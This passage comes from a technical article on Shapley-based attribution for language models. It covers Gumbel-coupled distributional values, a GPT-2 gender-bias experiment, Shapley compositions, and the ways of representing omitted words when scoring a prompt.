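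To find where the changes go, Franceschi and colleagues sort the tokens by how much each one's logit rose. This is the same as sorting by the ratio $R_j = p'_j/p_j$, from largest to smallest. Flips only ever go from a token further down this order to one higher up. With the tokens renumbered in that order, their formula for a flip from $s$ up to $r$ simplifies to

$$P(s \to r) = p_s\, p'_r \sum_{k=r}^{s-1} c_k, \qquad c_k = \frac{R_k - R_{k+1}}{(A_k + B_k R_k)(A_k + B_k R_{k+1})},$$

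where $A_k$ adds up $p'_j$ over the first $k$ tokens in the order and $B_k$ adds up $p_j$ over the rest.

In the example, token 2 comes first with a ratio of 2, then token 3 with 1, then token 1 with 0.5. Both $c_1$ and $c_2$ equal 0.385. A flip from token 1 to token 2 has probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.769 = 0.277. Flips from 1 to 3 and from 3 to 2 each have probability 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.385 = 0.023. Flips to token 3 are therefore as likely as flips from it, so its probability stays at 0.1.

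### Averaging over coalitions

The invented "Paris" game shows what the average over coalitions looks like. Its players are "capital", "Seine" and "France", and the earlier tables give the probabilities of "Paris" and "Rouen" for all eight coalitions. If every other token counts as a single outcome called "other", the Gumbel formulas and the Shapley weights give these transition probabilities:

| Flip | "capital" | "Seine" | "France" |
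|---|---|---|---|
| other to "Paris" | 0.263 | 0.183 | 0.411 |
| other to "Rouen" | 0.001 | 0.031 | 0.022 |
| "Rouen" to "Paris" | 0.034 | 0 | 0.001 |
| "Paris" to "Rouen" | 0 | 0.002 | 0.0002 |
| "Rouen" to other | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| **Any change (importance)** | **0.299** | **0.215** | **0.434** |

For each word, subtracting the flips out of "Paris" from the flips into it gives 0.297, 0.182 and 0.412, which are the ordinary Shapley values for the probability of "Paris". Franceschi and colleagues prove that the mean of a distributional value is always the list of ordinary Shapley values for all the token probabilities, so anyone who has the distributional value can recover the ordinary ones. The reverse is impossible because many different sets of flips have the same mean.

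The table also separates two things that the ordinary value for "Paris" runs together. "Capital" sometimes turns "Rouen" into "Paris", whereas "Seine" never does.

Franceschi and colleagues present transition probabilities as a way of making contrastive statements, but they differ from log-probability contrasts. "Seine" had a contrast of −0.92 for "Paris" against "Rouen", yet its transition probability from "Paris" to "Rouen" is only 0.002. Adding "Seine" mostly moves probability from the rest of the vocabulary to both cities, and "Rouen" grows by a larger factor because it starts with a tiny probability. The contrast depends on how much larger that factor is, whereas the transition probability measures how often "Rouen" actually replaces "Paris".

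The importance score is most useful when a player's effects cancel. In the XOR ("exclusive or") game of Franceschi and colleagues, the output is certain to be 1 if exactly one of the two players is present and certain to be 0 otherwise. Two negations in a sentence could behave roughly like this. Each player changes the output from 0 to 1 when it joins the empty coalition and from 1 to 0 when it joins the other player, so its Shapley value is ½(1) + ½(−1) = 0. Its distributional value is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and its importance score is 1 because it changes the output in both cases.

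With the Shapley weights and one noise draw shared by all coalitions, importance scores add up to the average number of times the output flips as the players join in random order. They therefore do not divide up a total in the way that Shapley values do. The sum is 2 in the XOR game, even though the output ends where it started. In the "Paris" game it is 0.948, slightly more than the 0.909 probability that the full prompt and the bare prompt give different outputs. The excess comes from draws in which one word flips the output and a later word flips it again.

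Other Shapley properties carry over in altered form. A player that never changes the output has a distributional value of zero with certainty, and symmetric players have the same distributional value. Efficiency holds for each draw of the noise: the players' average contributions for that draw sum to the total change from the bare prompt to the full one. This avoids the problem Naudot and colleagues found with freshly sampled answers, where the intermediate terms don't cancel.

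Linearity is the one Shapley axiom that does not carry over, because a weighted sum of two random tokens is not a token. Franceschi and colleagues replace it with a rule for mixtures. If a system uses one model with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.3, its transition probabilities are the average of the two models' transition probabilities, weighted 0.7 and 0.3.

They checked whether this changes the conclusions on Iris, a small classic dataset for classifying flowers into three species from four measurements. A common way to rank features across several classes is to add up their absolute Shapley values, though the sum has no clear meaning. That ranking differed from the importance ranking for about 80% of the flowers, and in about a third of those cases the two rankings had different top features. The choice of score therefore matters even for a simple model, but the comparison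 doesn't show which ranking a user should prefer.

### The cost of a large vocabulary

With a vocabulary of $d$ tokens, a distributional value has $d^2 - d + 1$ possible outcomes. That is seven for three tokens and about 40 billion for 200,000 tokens. At four bytes per probability, the larger vocabulary would require 160 gigabytes of storage for every word of the prompt.

Much of this is avoidable. For one pair of coalitions, the formula builds every transition probability from a few lists of length $d$, so any chosen flip can be computed without storing the whole table. The importance score needs only the chance of agreement, which takes one sort and one pass through the vocabulary. Averaging over coalitions is harder because each pair puts the tokens in a different order, so the short lists can't be combined across pairs. A user who wants every average transition has to store the full table.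 Franceschi and colleagues regard this overhead as minor next to the exponential number of coalitions. That is reasonable for a classifier with ten classes, but for a language model the table may be the first thing that doesn't fit in memory.

The practical remedy is to keep only some outcomes and merge the rest. An experiment on photographs kept the 25 most probable classes and merged the others into "other". Merging can change the results for the outcomes that remain. In the three-token example, merging tokens 1 and 2 gives one outcome with probability 0.9 and leaves token 3 at 0.1, both with and without the word. All flips to and from token 3 then disappear, although nothing about token 3 has changed.

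### Does the choice of noise matter?

Franceschi and colleagues state in Remark 3.4 that distributional values are the same for every exact reparameterisation. The three-token example contradicts this.

A simple alternative to Gumbel noise is to draw one number between 0 and 1, divide that interval into pieces as long as the token probabilities, and output the token whose piece contains the number. The chance that the word changes the output then depends on the order of the pieces. In the order 1, 2, 3, the pieces meet at 0.6 and 0.9 without the word, and at 0.3 and 0.9 with it. The output changes only if the number lies between 0.3 and 0.6, so the chance of a change is 0.30, all of it from token 1 to token 2. In the order 1, 3, 2, the pieces meet at 0.6 and 0.7 without the word, and at 0.3 and 0.4 with it. The output then changes if the number lies between 0.3 and 0.7, so the chance of a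 change is 0.40.

| Source of noise | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3 | 3 to 2 | Any change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One uniform draw, order 1, 2, 3 | 0.300 | 0 | 0 | 0.300 |
| Gumbel noise | 0.277 | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.323 |
| One uniform draw, order 1, 3, 2 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.400 |

All three methods are exact, since each gives every token its correct probability both with and without the word. They also give the same mean change in probability, a loss of 0.3 for token 1, a gain of 0.3 for token 2 and no change for token 3. The ordinary Shapley values therefore don't depend on which method is used, but the transition probabilities and the importance score do.

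The model fixes only the separate distributions of $f(x_{S \cup i})$ and $f(x_S)$. The distribution of their difference also depends on how the two terms vary together, which a coupling specifies. Writing both versions of the game as this difference, as the argument for Remark 3.4 does, therefore doesn't show that they are equal. Independent draws are a counterexample. They are rejected in Remark 3.6 of the same paper because they would assign effects to irrelevant words, but they also reproduce the model's distribution for each coalition exactly if $\varepsilon$ holds a separate random number for each coalition and $g$ picks the right one. An appendix more accurately describes shared noise as one possible assumption about dependence among others.

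Work on causal inference reached the same conclusion. What a model would have produced without a word in its input, given what it produced with that word, is a counterfactual question. *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms* (Lorberbom, Maddison and colleagues, 2021) shows that choosing a mechanism to answer such questions amounts to choosing a coupling, and that experiments on the system can't identify the right one. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point for language models. A model's logits determine how likely each token is but not how the sampling works, and two samplers with identical probabilities can imply different counterfactuals.

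Sinnott, Karimi and Kohandel (2026) note in *TACC*, a study of causal models with discrete outcomes, that the usual methods coincide when there are only two possible outcomes. With three or more, infinitely many couplings fit the same two distributions. In their simulations, where they knew the true mechanism, using the wrong coupling made counterfactual errors three to nine times as large even when the model fitted the data equally well, and more data did not help.

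That result does not transfer directly to a language model, which has no hidden mechanism for an analyst to get wrong. The randomness comes from the sampling code, which whoever runs the model can choose. Choosing a coupling therefore means deciding what a "flip" should mean, and an importance score is incomplete if it is reported without the coupling.

### Reasons to use Gumbel noise

There is still a good case for using Gumbel noise by default. Oberst and Sontag (2019) give the most intuitive argument in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*. Their condition, counterfactual stability, allows an outcome to change from $s$ to $r$ only if $r$ became more likely relative to $s$, and they prove that Gumbel noise satisfies it. However, the condition does not determine a unique set of numbers, since every flip in the table above satisfies it under all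 three methods.

Gumbel noise avoids some bad behaviour that a uniform draw can cause in large vocabularies. Suppose a word raises one token's probability from 0.1 to 0.2 and lowers another's from 0.2 to 0.1, while 70 other tokens stay at 0.01 each. If the uniform draw assigns the rising token the first interval between 0 and 1 and the falling token the last, the intervals for the other 70 tokens all shift by 0.1, ten times their width. The output then changes 80% of the time, mostly between tokens whose probabilities stayed the same. With Gumbel noise it changes 16% of the time, and the lowest possible figure is 10%.

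Franceschi and colleagues suggest that someone who can only sample from a model may share noise between calls by resetting the random seed before each one. The sampling code then determines the coupling, and code that picks a token by comparing a single uniform draw with cumulative probabilities in vocabulary order could produce the 80%.

The lowest possible chance of a change is the total variation distance $D$, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. A coupling that achieves this minimum is called maximal. Gumbel noise is not always maximal, since its chance of a change here is 0.323 and $D$ is 0.30. Lorberbom and colleagues prove that no rule with shared noise can be maximal for every pair of distributions.

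*Maximally Consistent Sampling and the Jaccard Index of Probability Distributions* (Moulton and Jiang, 2018) gives a small example that shows why three distributions can't always be maximally coupled in every pair at once. Each distribution splits the probability equally between two tokens: 1 and 2, 1 and 3, and 2 and 3. A maximal coupling of any two makes them agree half the time. But if the first two both produce token 1, the third can't, so it agrees with neither. The same holds for the other pairs, so at most one pair can agree on any draw, and the three chances of agreement can't add up to more than 1. Gumbel noise gives each pair a one-third chance of agreeing.

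Moulton and Jiang also prove that no method can make one pair of distributions agree more often than Gumbel noise does without making some other pair agree less often. That other pair is at least as similar as the first. Daliri, Musco and Suresh (2024), in *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding*, add that Gumbel noise changes the output with probability at most $2D/(1+D)$, which is always less than twice the minimum. They also compare it with Weighted MinHash, another exact way of drawing from two distributions with shared random numbers. The two methods tie in the three-token example, but for the distributions (½, ½, 0) and (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), Gumbel noise changes the output a third of the time, which is the minimum, and Weighted MinHash changes it five-twelfths of the time.

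Daliri and colleagues tested both methods on speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for a larger one to check. Gumbel noise often came close to the minimum there. They compared next-token distributions from two models given the same text, and distributions from one model given a full prompt and a fragment of it may differ more.

The distributional value depends only on pairs of coalitions that differ by one player, so each pair could be given its own maximal coupling. The importance score would then be the average total variation distance. In the "Paris" game this gives 0.297, 0.214 and 0.433, almost the same as before. However, the coalitions would no longer all share a single noise draw, so efficiency would not hold draw by draw. The average distance is still worth reporting next to the Gumbel score because it requires no assumption about noise.

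Ravfogel and colleagues defend Gumbel noise with what they acknowledge is an appeal to tradition. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that people choose by adding independent random noise to the attractiveness of each option and picking the option with the highest total. If a language model's sampling has this form and must reproduce the softmax, the noise has to be Gumbel noise.

They also report that Chatzi and colleagues generated alternative versions of texts after changing the prompt, and found that versions that reused Gumbel noise stayed closer to the originals than those from uniform draws. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses the same property to rewrite student essays. It records the noise behind an essay, changes the target score in the prompt, and replays the noise so that the new essay resembles the old one.

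Gumbel noise ignores any natural order among the outcomes. If a model must answer with a rating from 1 to 5, for example, the noise treats 4 and 5 as no more alike than 1 and 5. For ordered outcomes, Sinnott and colleagues recommend a single shared threshold, so that an influence towards higher ratings never turns a 4 into a 3.

### A gender experiment on GPT-2

Franceschi and colleagues applied the method to gender stereotypes in the standard GPT-2 model and the larger GPT-2 XL. They asked ChatGPT to rephrase a sentence such as "She works as a" several times, then to change the gender of the subject in each version. This produced matching sets of female and male sentences.

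In the formal set-up, one player stands for the female gender and each of the others stands for one sentence. The coalition weights are nonzero only for coalitions with exactly one sentence, so the distributional value of the gender player is the average, over the rephrasings, of the Gumbel transitions from the "he" version to the "she" version. The experiment removes no tokens and forms no coalitions of words, so it shows what distributional values look like for a language model but does not attribute a prediction to the words of a prompt.

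The models' softmax covered only roughly 100 continuations. The list combined manual picks, ChatGPT's suggestions and the most probable continuations under the standard GPT-2, excluding articles, prepositions and common adjectives.

| Sentence | Model | Any change | Largest transitions, from "he" to "she" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "… works as a" | GPT-2 | 0.801 | pilot to nurse 0.295; pilot to volunteer 0.122; manager to designer 0.119 |
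| | GPT-2 XL | 0.458 | lawyer to nurse 0.072; designer to volunteer 0.071; pilot to doctor 0.065 |
| "… wanted to go to the … with friends" | GPT-2 | 0.280 | game to school 0.100; game to party 0.042; bar to party 0.029 |
| | GPT-2 XL | 0.126 | bar to house 0.061; party to school 0.044; house to school 0.007 |

Changing the subject's gender changes the job in 80% of draws from GPT-2 and 46% of draws from GPT-2 XL. It changes the outing with friends in 28% and 13% of draws, respectively. The three most common switches from one job to another make up two thirds of all job changes in GPT-2 but under half in GPT-2 XL, where the effect is spread over many small shifts.

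These figures depend on Gumbel noise, but the bound from Daliri and colleagues limits how much. The smaller model's average importance of 0.801 implies that the average total variation distance between its "he" and "she" distributions lies between 0.67 and 0.80. For GPT-2 XL, the distance lies between 0.30 and 0.46. These ranges do not overlap, so the smaller model responds more strongly to gender on this list of jobs, whichever coupling is used. The ranges for the outing, 0.16 to 0.28 and 0.07 to 0.13, do not overlap either.

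Individual transitions are less certain, because a different coupling could send some of the "pilot" draws to "volunteer" or "designer" instead of "nurse". Under any coupling, though, a flip from "pilot" to "nurse" can't happen more often than "pilot" occurs with "he" or "nurse" occurs with "she". So on average GPT-2 must have given at least 29% of the probability on the list to "pilot" with "he", and at least 29% to "nurse" with "she".

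The comparison between the models has other weaknesses. The list of continuations included the most probable ones for the standard GPT-2 but not those for GPT-2 XL, and a model's response to gender could look weaker on a list made for another model. One of the rephrasings, "At the [] with her friends is where she wanted to be", has its gendered words after the blank. GPT-2 uses only the preceding text to predict a token, so those words can't affect its next-token probabilities at the blank. They can matter only if the score also covers the rest of the sentence, and then it is no longer a next-token probability.

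### Shapley compositions

Noé and colleagues attribute the whole distribution without random draws. They treat a model's output as a point on the probability simplex, the set of all lists of positive numbers that add up to one. For three tokens, the simplex is a triangle. Ordinary subtraction of two distributions gives a result outside the simplex, because its entries add up to zero and some are negative. They therefore use the Aitchison geometry, a system of arithmetic that statisticians developed for proportions. In this system, "adding" two distributions means multiplying them entry by entry and rescaling the result so that it adds up to one, and "subtracting" means dividing and rescaling.

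In the three-token example, dividing each token's probability with the word by its probability without the word gives 0.5, 2 and 1. Rescaled to sum to 1, these values become (0.14, 0.57, 0.29), so the word's marginal contribution is itself a distribution. Only the ratios between its entries are meaningful. The second entry is four times the first, so the word multiplied the odds of token 2 against token 1 by four. An irrelevant word would give three equal entries.

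A Shapley composition averages these contributions with the usual Shapley weights, using the simplex's own version of addition. Noé and colleagues prove that it is the only attribution that satisfies linearity, symmetry and efficiency in this geometry. The calculation is simpler than it sounds. One computes the ordinary Shapley value of each token's log-probability, exponentiates, and rescales. For the "Paris" game this gives:

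| Word | "Paris" | "Rouen" | other |
|---|---|---|---|
| "capital" | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| "Seine" | 0.28 | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| "France" | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.03 |

Multiplying the baseline distribution (0.01, 0.001, 0.989) by all three rows and rescaling gives (0.90, 0.02, 0.08), the model's output for the full prompt. The rows also give every two-token contrast. In the row for "Seine", the entry for "Rouen" is 2.5 times the entry for "Paris". The logarithm of that ratio is 0.92, the amount by which "Seine" favoured "Rouen" in the earlier contrast.

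Compositions also have lengths and angles, which measure how strongly each word shifts the distribution and whether two words shift it in similar directions. "Seine" and "France" have lengths of about 2.3, and "capital" has a length of 1.3. The angle between "Seine" and "France" is about 36 degrees, compared with 68 degrees between "Seine" and "capital". "Seine" ranks above "capital" by length, as it did when the payoff was the log-probability, whereas the importance score ranked "capital" higher.

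The main advantage of compositions over distributional values is that they need no coupling. But they don't show flips, because a row of the table gives only the change in relative odds, not how often "Seine" would change one answer to another.

They are also sensitive to tiny probabilities, as log-probabilities are, and a large vocabulary makes this worse. The length of a composition weighs the log-ratios of all tokens equally, however improbable. If deleting a word shifts the odds among 100,000 tokens that the model almost never produces, those tokens can dominate the length even when the likely answers stay the same. Noé and colleagues demonstrated the method on small classifiers, where this problem hardly arises. For a language model, one would probably have to restrict the vocabulary first, and the choice of tokens would then affect the result, as it did in the GPT-2 experiment.

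## What does the model see when a word is left out?

Every payoff so far, whether a probability, a contrast or a whole distribution, came from running the model on prompts with some words left out. But a language model has no input that means "there is no word here", so anyone computing an attribution has to either close the gap or fill it. In a worked example later in this section, that choice changes a word's score more than tenfold.

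### Ways to leave out a word

Deleting "capital" from the prompt "The capital of France is" leaves "The of France is". The remaining tokens are all ordinary, but the grammar no longer works, and every word after the gap moves one place to the left. Language models use each token's position as well as its identity, so the shift is a second change to the input. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) adds that the shortened text must be tokenized again, which can split the neighbouring words differently.

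Deleting a word can leave a normal sentence with a different meaning. Without "not", "The film was not good" becomes "The film was good". Training data contain plenty of sentences like this, but the attribution then compares the model's outputs for two opposite claims. Training data also include some text with missing words, such as typos, headlines and notes, but few texts that lack a random half of their words.

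Replacing a missing word with a placeholder keeps the other words in position. *TextGenSHAP* (Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues, 2023), a method for long documents, uses the padding token that normally fills up short inputs. But the network processes a placeholder like any other token, so the placeholder itself can change the prediction. In an example from *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020), a film-review classifier rated "It's also, clearly, great fun" as positive with probability 0.979. When a padding token replaced the second comma, the probability fell to 0.890. The strange token is more likely to have caused this drop than the loss of the comma.

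Text-diffusion models learn what a placeholder means because they train by filling in masked tokens. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes the mask token of one such model as a learned representation of "no information". It adds that autoregressive models, which predict text from left to right and include most chatbots, have no trained equivalent. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) nevertheless replaces words in prompts, such as "green" in "He is a green hand", with a mask token. It states that this introduces no out-of-distribution artifacts (effects of input unlike the training data). That is hard to accept for a model that never trained on the token. At best, the model might treat the token like the blank in a school exercise, and its predictions would then lean toward the text that typically follows in such exercises.

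One can also leave the text unchanged and block attention, the mechanism through which each position in the network draws information from earlier ones. If no other position can draw on "capital", the word has no influence, and the other words keep their positions. The block has to apply in every layer from the start of processing, because otherwise later words absorb the information and pass it on. Blocking attention to the last token of a prompt doesn't remove it, because the network computes its prediction at that position, starting from the token itself. In the GPT-2 example about unicorns, this method could not have removed the final "a", which had the largest score. Autoregressive models ordinarily train with every earlier token visible, so a sentence with a blocked word in the middle is also unlike their training data.

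Some evidence favours blocking attention. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* compared it with five alternatives on 100 questions about images. It removed the whole image by each method and measured how far the model's answer was from its answer to the question alone. The KL divergence was 0.37 with attention blocked, about 1.4 with padding or average values in place of the image tokens, and between 2.7 and 3.3 with a black, grey or blurred image. The question alone is a natural standard of comparison, but there is nothing similar for a sentence with one word left out.

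In the same experiment, changing the removal rule hardly changed how the 100 answers ranked by reliance on the text. Rank correlations with the blocked-attention version were at least 0.947, although the average score ranged from −0.33 to −0.61. However, three of the alternatives still blocked attention to absent words, so the agreement is weaker evidence about text than about images.

The remaining options replace the omitted word with real words. A single replacement can be fluent, as in "The president of France is", and it keeps the positions intact if it has the same number of tokens. But the new word has its own meaning, so the score measures the difference between "capital" and "president". *ReAGent* (2024), an attribution method for text generation, takes its replacements from RoBERTa, a model trained to fill gaps. In one comparison, its scoring procedure took 244 steps on average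 with these replacements. It often took thousands with random words, or random words of the same part of speech, and the scores were not consistently more faithful.

Averaging the model's output over many replacements makes the result less dependent on any one of them. Kim and colleagues weighted each replacement by its probability under BERT, an earlier gap-filling model. In the film review, replacing the comma with "not" would cut the positive probability to 0.457, but "not" barely affects the average because its probability under BERT was only 0.002. Across 500 explanations, words that people had tagged as neutral averaged a score of 0.053 with this weighting, compared with 0.175 when a padding token replaced them.

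### How unnatural are the altered texts?

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how often removing tokens from film reviews produces text that a model treats as improbable. They used attribution methods to select 10% to 50% of the tokens in each review, removed those tokens in several ways, and counted how many of the resulting texts the model assigned a lower probability than 99% of the original reviews. The table gives the percentages for an instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2b. Its columns show three of the attribution methods, the last of which estimates Shapley values.

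| Removal rule | Gradient norm | Erasure | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the tokens | 19.9 | 32.8 | 81.4 |
| Insert an "unknown word" token | 97.5 | 97.3 | 99.8 |
| Insert a mask token | 94.8 | 93.3 | 98.5 |
| Block attention | 80.9 | 62.6 | 74.1 |
| Rewrite with Pythia-1.4B | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Rewrite with Pythia-2.8B | 2.6 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| Rewrite with GPT-J | 8.3 | 10.9 | 6.4 |

Placeholders give the worst results, and the results for deletion vary greatly with the choice of tokens. Elsewhere in the study, the tokens KernelSHAP chose did little better than random ones, so the results in its column may be the closest to those for the random subsets in a Shapley calculation.

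The measure probably exaggerates the problem for some rules. A row of mask tokens is improbable text. Blocking attention also removes useful context, so even a model that handled missing words perfectly would predict the rest of a review less accurately. But a low figure does not always mean that the text reads normally. A version of Gemma that Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh had fine-tuned to classify the reviews stayed below 2.5% under every rule in the table. They connect this with earlier evidence that fine-tuning makes models less sensitive to unusual style, so the text was just as broken but the model was no longer sensitive to it.

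The three rewriting models produced natural text, but they were instructed to change the classifier's answer. They replaced evidence for one label with evidence for another, which works for testing attributions but isn't a neutral way to remove a word.

### The empty coalition

When all players are absent, the removal rule alone determines what is left. Deletion leaves only the words that were never players, if there are any. Placeholders leave a row of identical tokens, which still reveals how long the prompt was. Averaging gives the model's typical output over all prompts of that form. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* keeps the chat formatting and the yes-or-no instruction in place throughout, so the "empty" prompt still specifies what kind of answer to give. Keeping these parts fixed is often sensible, because a user wants to know why the model answered "yes", not why it answered in English.

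The baseline determines the total to be shared. If only the empty coalition's payoff changes, every player's share moves by the same amount, because that payoff has a weight of $1/n$ in each share. Suppose the bare prompt in the "Paris" game had given "Paris" a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.01. The total on the log scale would rise from 4.50 to 6.80, and each of the three words would gain 0.77. The ranking would stay the same, although a word with a slightly negative share could become positive. In a game with 100 players, each would gain only 0.02. A strange baseline by itself therefore has a limited effect on the shares. The prompts with only some of the words left out matter more, because they affect different words differently.

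### Natural text or the model's own dependence

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, describe the choice of replacements in geometric terms. Real data occupy a thin region, or manifold, within the space of all possible inputs, much as sensible sentences are a tiny fraction of all strings of tokens. Let $f$ be the model's output, $x_S$ the words that are present, and $x'_{\bar S}$ the replacements for the others. The off-manifold payoff draws replacements without regard to the words that remain:

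$$v_{\text{off}}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim p(x')}\bigl[f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})\bigr].$$

The on-manifold payoff draws only replacements that fit them:

$$v_{\text{on}}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim p(x' \mid x_S)}\bigl[f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})\bigr].$$

*Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) lists the same pair for language models as interventional and observational expectation. Deletion, placeholders and blocked attention are also off-manifold in the broad sense, because they give the model inputs unlike its training data.

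Frye and colleagues show that the off-manifold payoff can fail badly, using an experiment where they knew the right answer. They generated data with 20 features that are normally all near 0 or all near 1. In the outliers, the first five features disagreed with the rest. A detector found every outlier, and a correct explanation should give those five features the highest scores. Off-manifold Shapley values failed to do so for a quarter of the outliers when the data had little noise and for two thirds when the data had the most noise. The removal rule caused these failures because it mixed features from different examples, which created new outliers. On-manifold values made far fewer mistakes.

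An invented game shows a different weakness of the on-manifold payoff. A model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 if the prompt names France and 0.1 if it names another country, and it ignores the word "Seine". Only 25% of comparable texts name France, but 95% of those that mention the Seine do.

| Words present | Off-manifold payoff | On-manifold payoff |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| "Seine" | 0.30 | 0.86 |
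| "France" | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| both | 0.90 | 0.90 |

With off-manifold removal, "France" gets the whole rise of 0.60 and "Seine" gets nothing. With on-manifold removal, "France" gets 0.32 and "Seine" gets 0.28, because the removal rule uses "Seine" to predict that the missing country is France. The null-player axiom doesn't prevent this, because "Seine" does change the payoff in the on-manifold game.

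Researchers disagree on whether such credit is a fault, as Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022) report in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*. It would mislead someone who wants to know which word to edit, since deleting "Seine" would not change this model's answer. But someone auditing a model for discrimination may want it. Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict whether people earn more than $50,000 a year, then fine-tuned it with a penalty for using their sex. The fine-tuned network made the same predictions for 98.5% of the data, presumably by inferring sex from other features. Its off-manifold score for sex fell to zero, while the on-manifold scores of the two networks were similar.

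A further reason for caution is that on-manifold attributions reveal less about a particular language model the better it predicts text. Frye and colleagues prove that, for a perfect model, the on-manifold payoff equals the true probability of the outcome given the features in $S$. Pretraining pushes a language model towards this ideal by rewarding accurate next-token prediction. As the model gets closer, its on-manifold attributions increasingly describe how words predict one another in text. Two models that behave identically on all natural text get identical on-manifold explanations, even if a single typo would make one of them fail.

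### Attempts at a middle way

Yeh and colleagues set out axioms for a payoff that takes account of both the model and the data, and prove that only one payoff, which they call the Joint Baseline, meets them. It uses a fixed baseline input but weights the model's output by how probable the altered input is, so the model's behaviour on absurd inputs has little effect on the scores. The weighting also makes it hard to manipulate the scores by changing the model only where data are rare. They find that both older kinds of payoff are vulnerable to this manipulation.

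A language model could supply the necessary probabilities itself. But the probability of a text shrinks with each added token, and the probabilities of two versions of a prompt can differ by many orders of magnitude. The payoff could then depend mostly on how natural each version is and only slightly on the token we want to explain.

Any game can be split into pieces, each tied to one group of players. *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values* (Ren, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) proposes that a good stand-in for an absent input should remove every piece that involves the input and create no new ones. In the paper's example, a model outputs $(x-2)(y-3)$, where $x=3$ and $y=4$. If $x=2$ and $y=3$ represent absence, the output is zero whenever either input is absent, so the model has a single interaction worth 1 and each input gets half. If 1 represents absence for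 both inputs, each input also seems to have a separate effect, and the shares become −1 for $x$ and 0 for $y$.

In tests on two sets of small images, Ren and colleagues computed the ratio of leftover and newly created effects to the original ones. Setting pixels to zero gave ratios of 1.17 and 0.66, context-dependent replacements gave 0.38 and 0.40, and learned baselines gave 0.22 and 0.12. The learned baselines were trained towards this criterion, so it is unsurprising that they did best on it, and a simple explanation is not always true. Still, Ren and colleagues make the useful point that an input that looks odd to a person need not confuse a given network, which is a reason not to judge inputs by appearance.

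A third approach corrects the model's outputs for altered inputs. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) studied a classifier that correctly found a tumour in a brain scan but switched to "healthy" when they masked irrelevant parts of the image. They call this kind of systematic skew missingness bias and measure it by how far the frequencies of the predicted classes shift when inputs go missing. To correct it, they replace the logits $z$ for an altered input with $Wz + b$, choosing the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ so that the corrected prediction matches the model's prediction for the intact input as often as possible.

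The target of this correction is awkward for attribution because attribution depends on the answer changing when an important word is removed. A single linear correction can't restore the missing information, so it should mostly remove the general skew. However, Sridhar and colleagues recommend separate corrections for different proportions of missing inputs, so calculating a word's marginal contribution may involve comparing outputs with different corrections.

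Another obstacle is the size of the correction, which has $m^2 + m$ parameters for $m$ possible outputs. That is 20 parameters for a question with four options, but about 40 billion for a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens. The language experiments used multiple-choice medical questions, and the reported improvement in SHAP rankings came from the brain scans. For large vocabularies, Sridhar and colleagues warn of overfitting and suggest a diagonal matrix instead.

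The most direct solution is to train a network on inputs with gaps. Frye and colleagues train a second network to predict the on-manifold payoff from partial inputs. Once trained, it needs one run per coalition. Yeh and colleagues object that this network is harder to train than the original model. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible network, fitted to a finite dataset, ends up averaging over the examples that match the inputs still present. If no other example matches, every feature gets the same score. This would soon happen with prompts, since few texts share even a handful of words in the same positions.

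A diffusion model is already trained this way. It learns to predict masked tokens from whatever else is visible, so if it learned well, its predictions should be roughly the average over plausible contents of the gaps. Its predictions with words missing would then be close to the on-manifold payoff, and any credit to "Seine" would reflect an inference the model makes when "France" is hidden. This doesn't help explain an autoregressive model, because a different network would have to stand in for it.

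### Averaging out one word with Bayes's rule

Shilpika and colleagues found a way to get on-manifold replacements from an ordinary left-to-right model. Write the prompt as $a, w, b$, where $w$ is the token to explain, $a$ is the text before it and $b$ the text after it, and call the response $r$. Their attribution score is

$$A(w) = \ln \frac{P(r \mid a, w, b)}{P(r \mid a, \cdot, b)},$$

where the dot means that some token stands between $a$ and $b$ but its identity is unknown. The numerator is simply the probability of the response after the full prompt. The denominator is an average over every token $w'$ in the vocabulary:

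$$P(r \mid a, \cdot, b) = \sum_{w'} P(r \mid a, w', b)\, P(w' \mid a, \cdot, b).$$

The first factor again comes straight from the model. The second is the probability of $w'$ given the text on both sides, whereas the model predicts a token only from the text before it. Bayes's rule fills this gap:

$$P(w' \mid a, \cdot, b) = \frac{P(w' \mid a)\, P(b \mid a, w')}{\sum_{w''} P(w'' \mid a)\, P(b \mid a, w'')}.$$

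Each term on the right is a next-token probability or a product of several. The formula multiplies the chance that the model would write $w'$ after $a$ by the chance that it would then continue with $b$, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. In the full score at the end of Shilpika and colleagues' derivation, the factor $P(w' \mid a)$ appears twice in the averaged term. This seems to be a slip, since the preceding steps require it only once.

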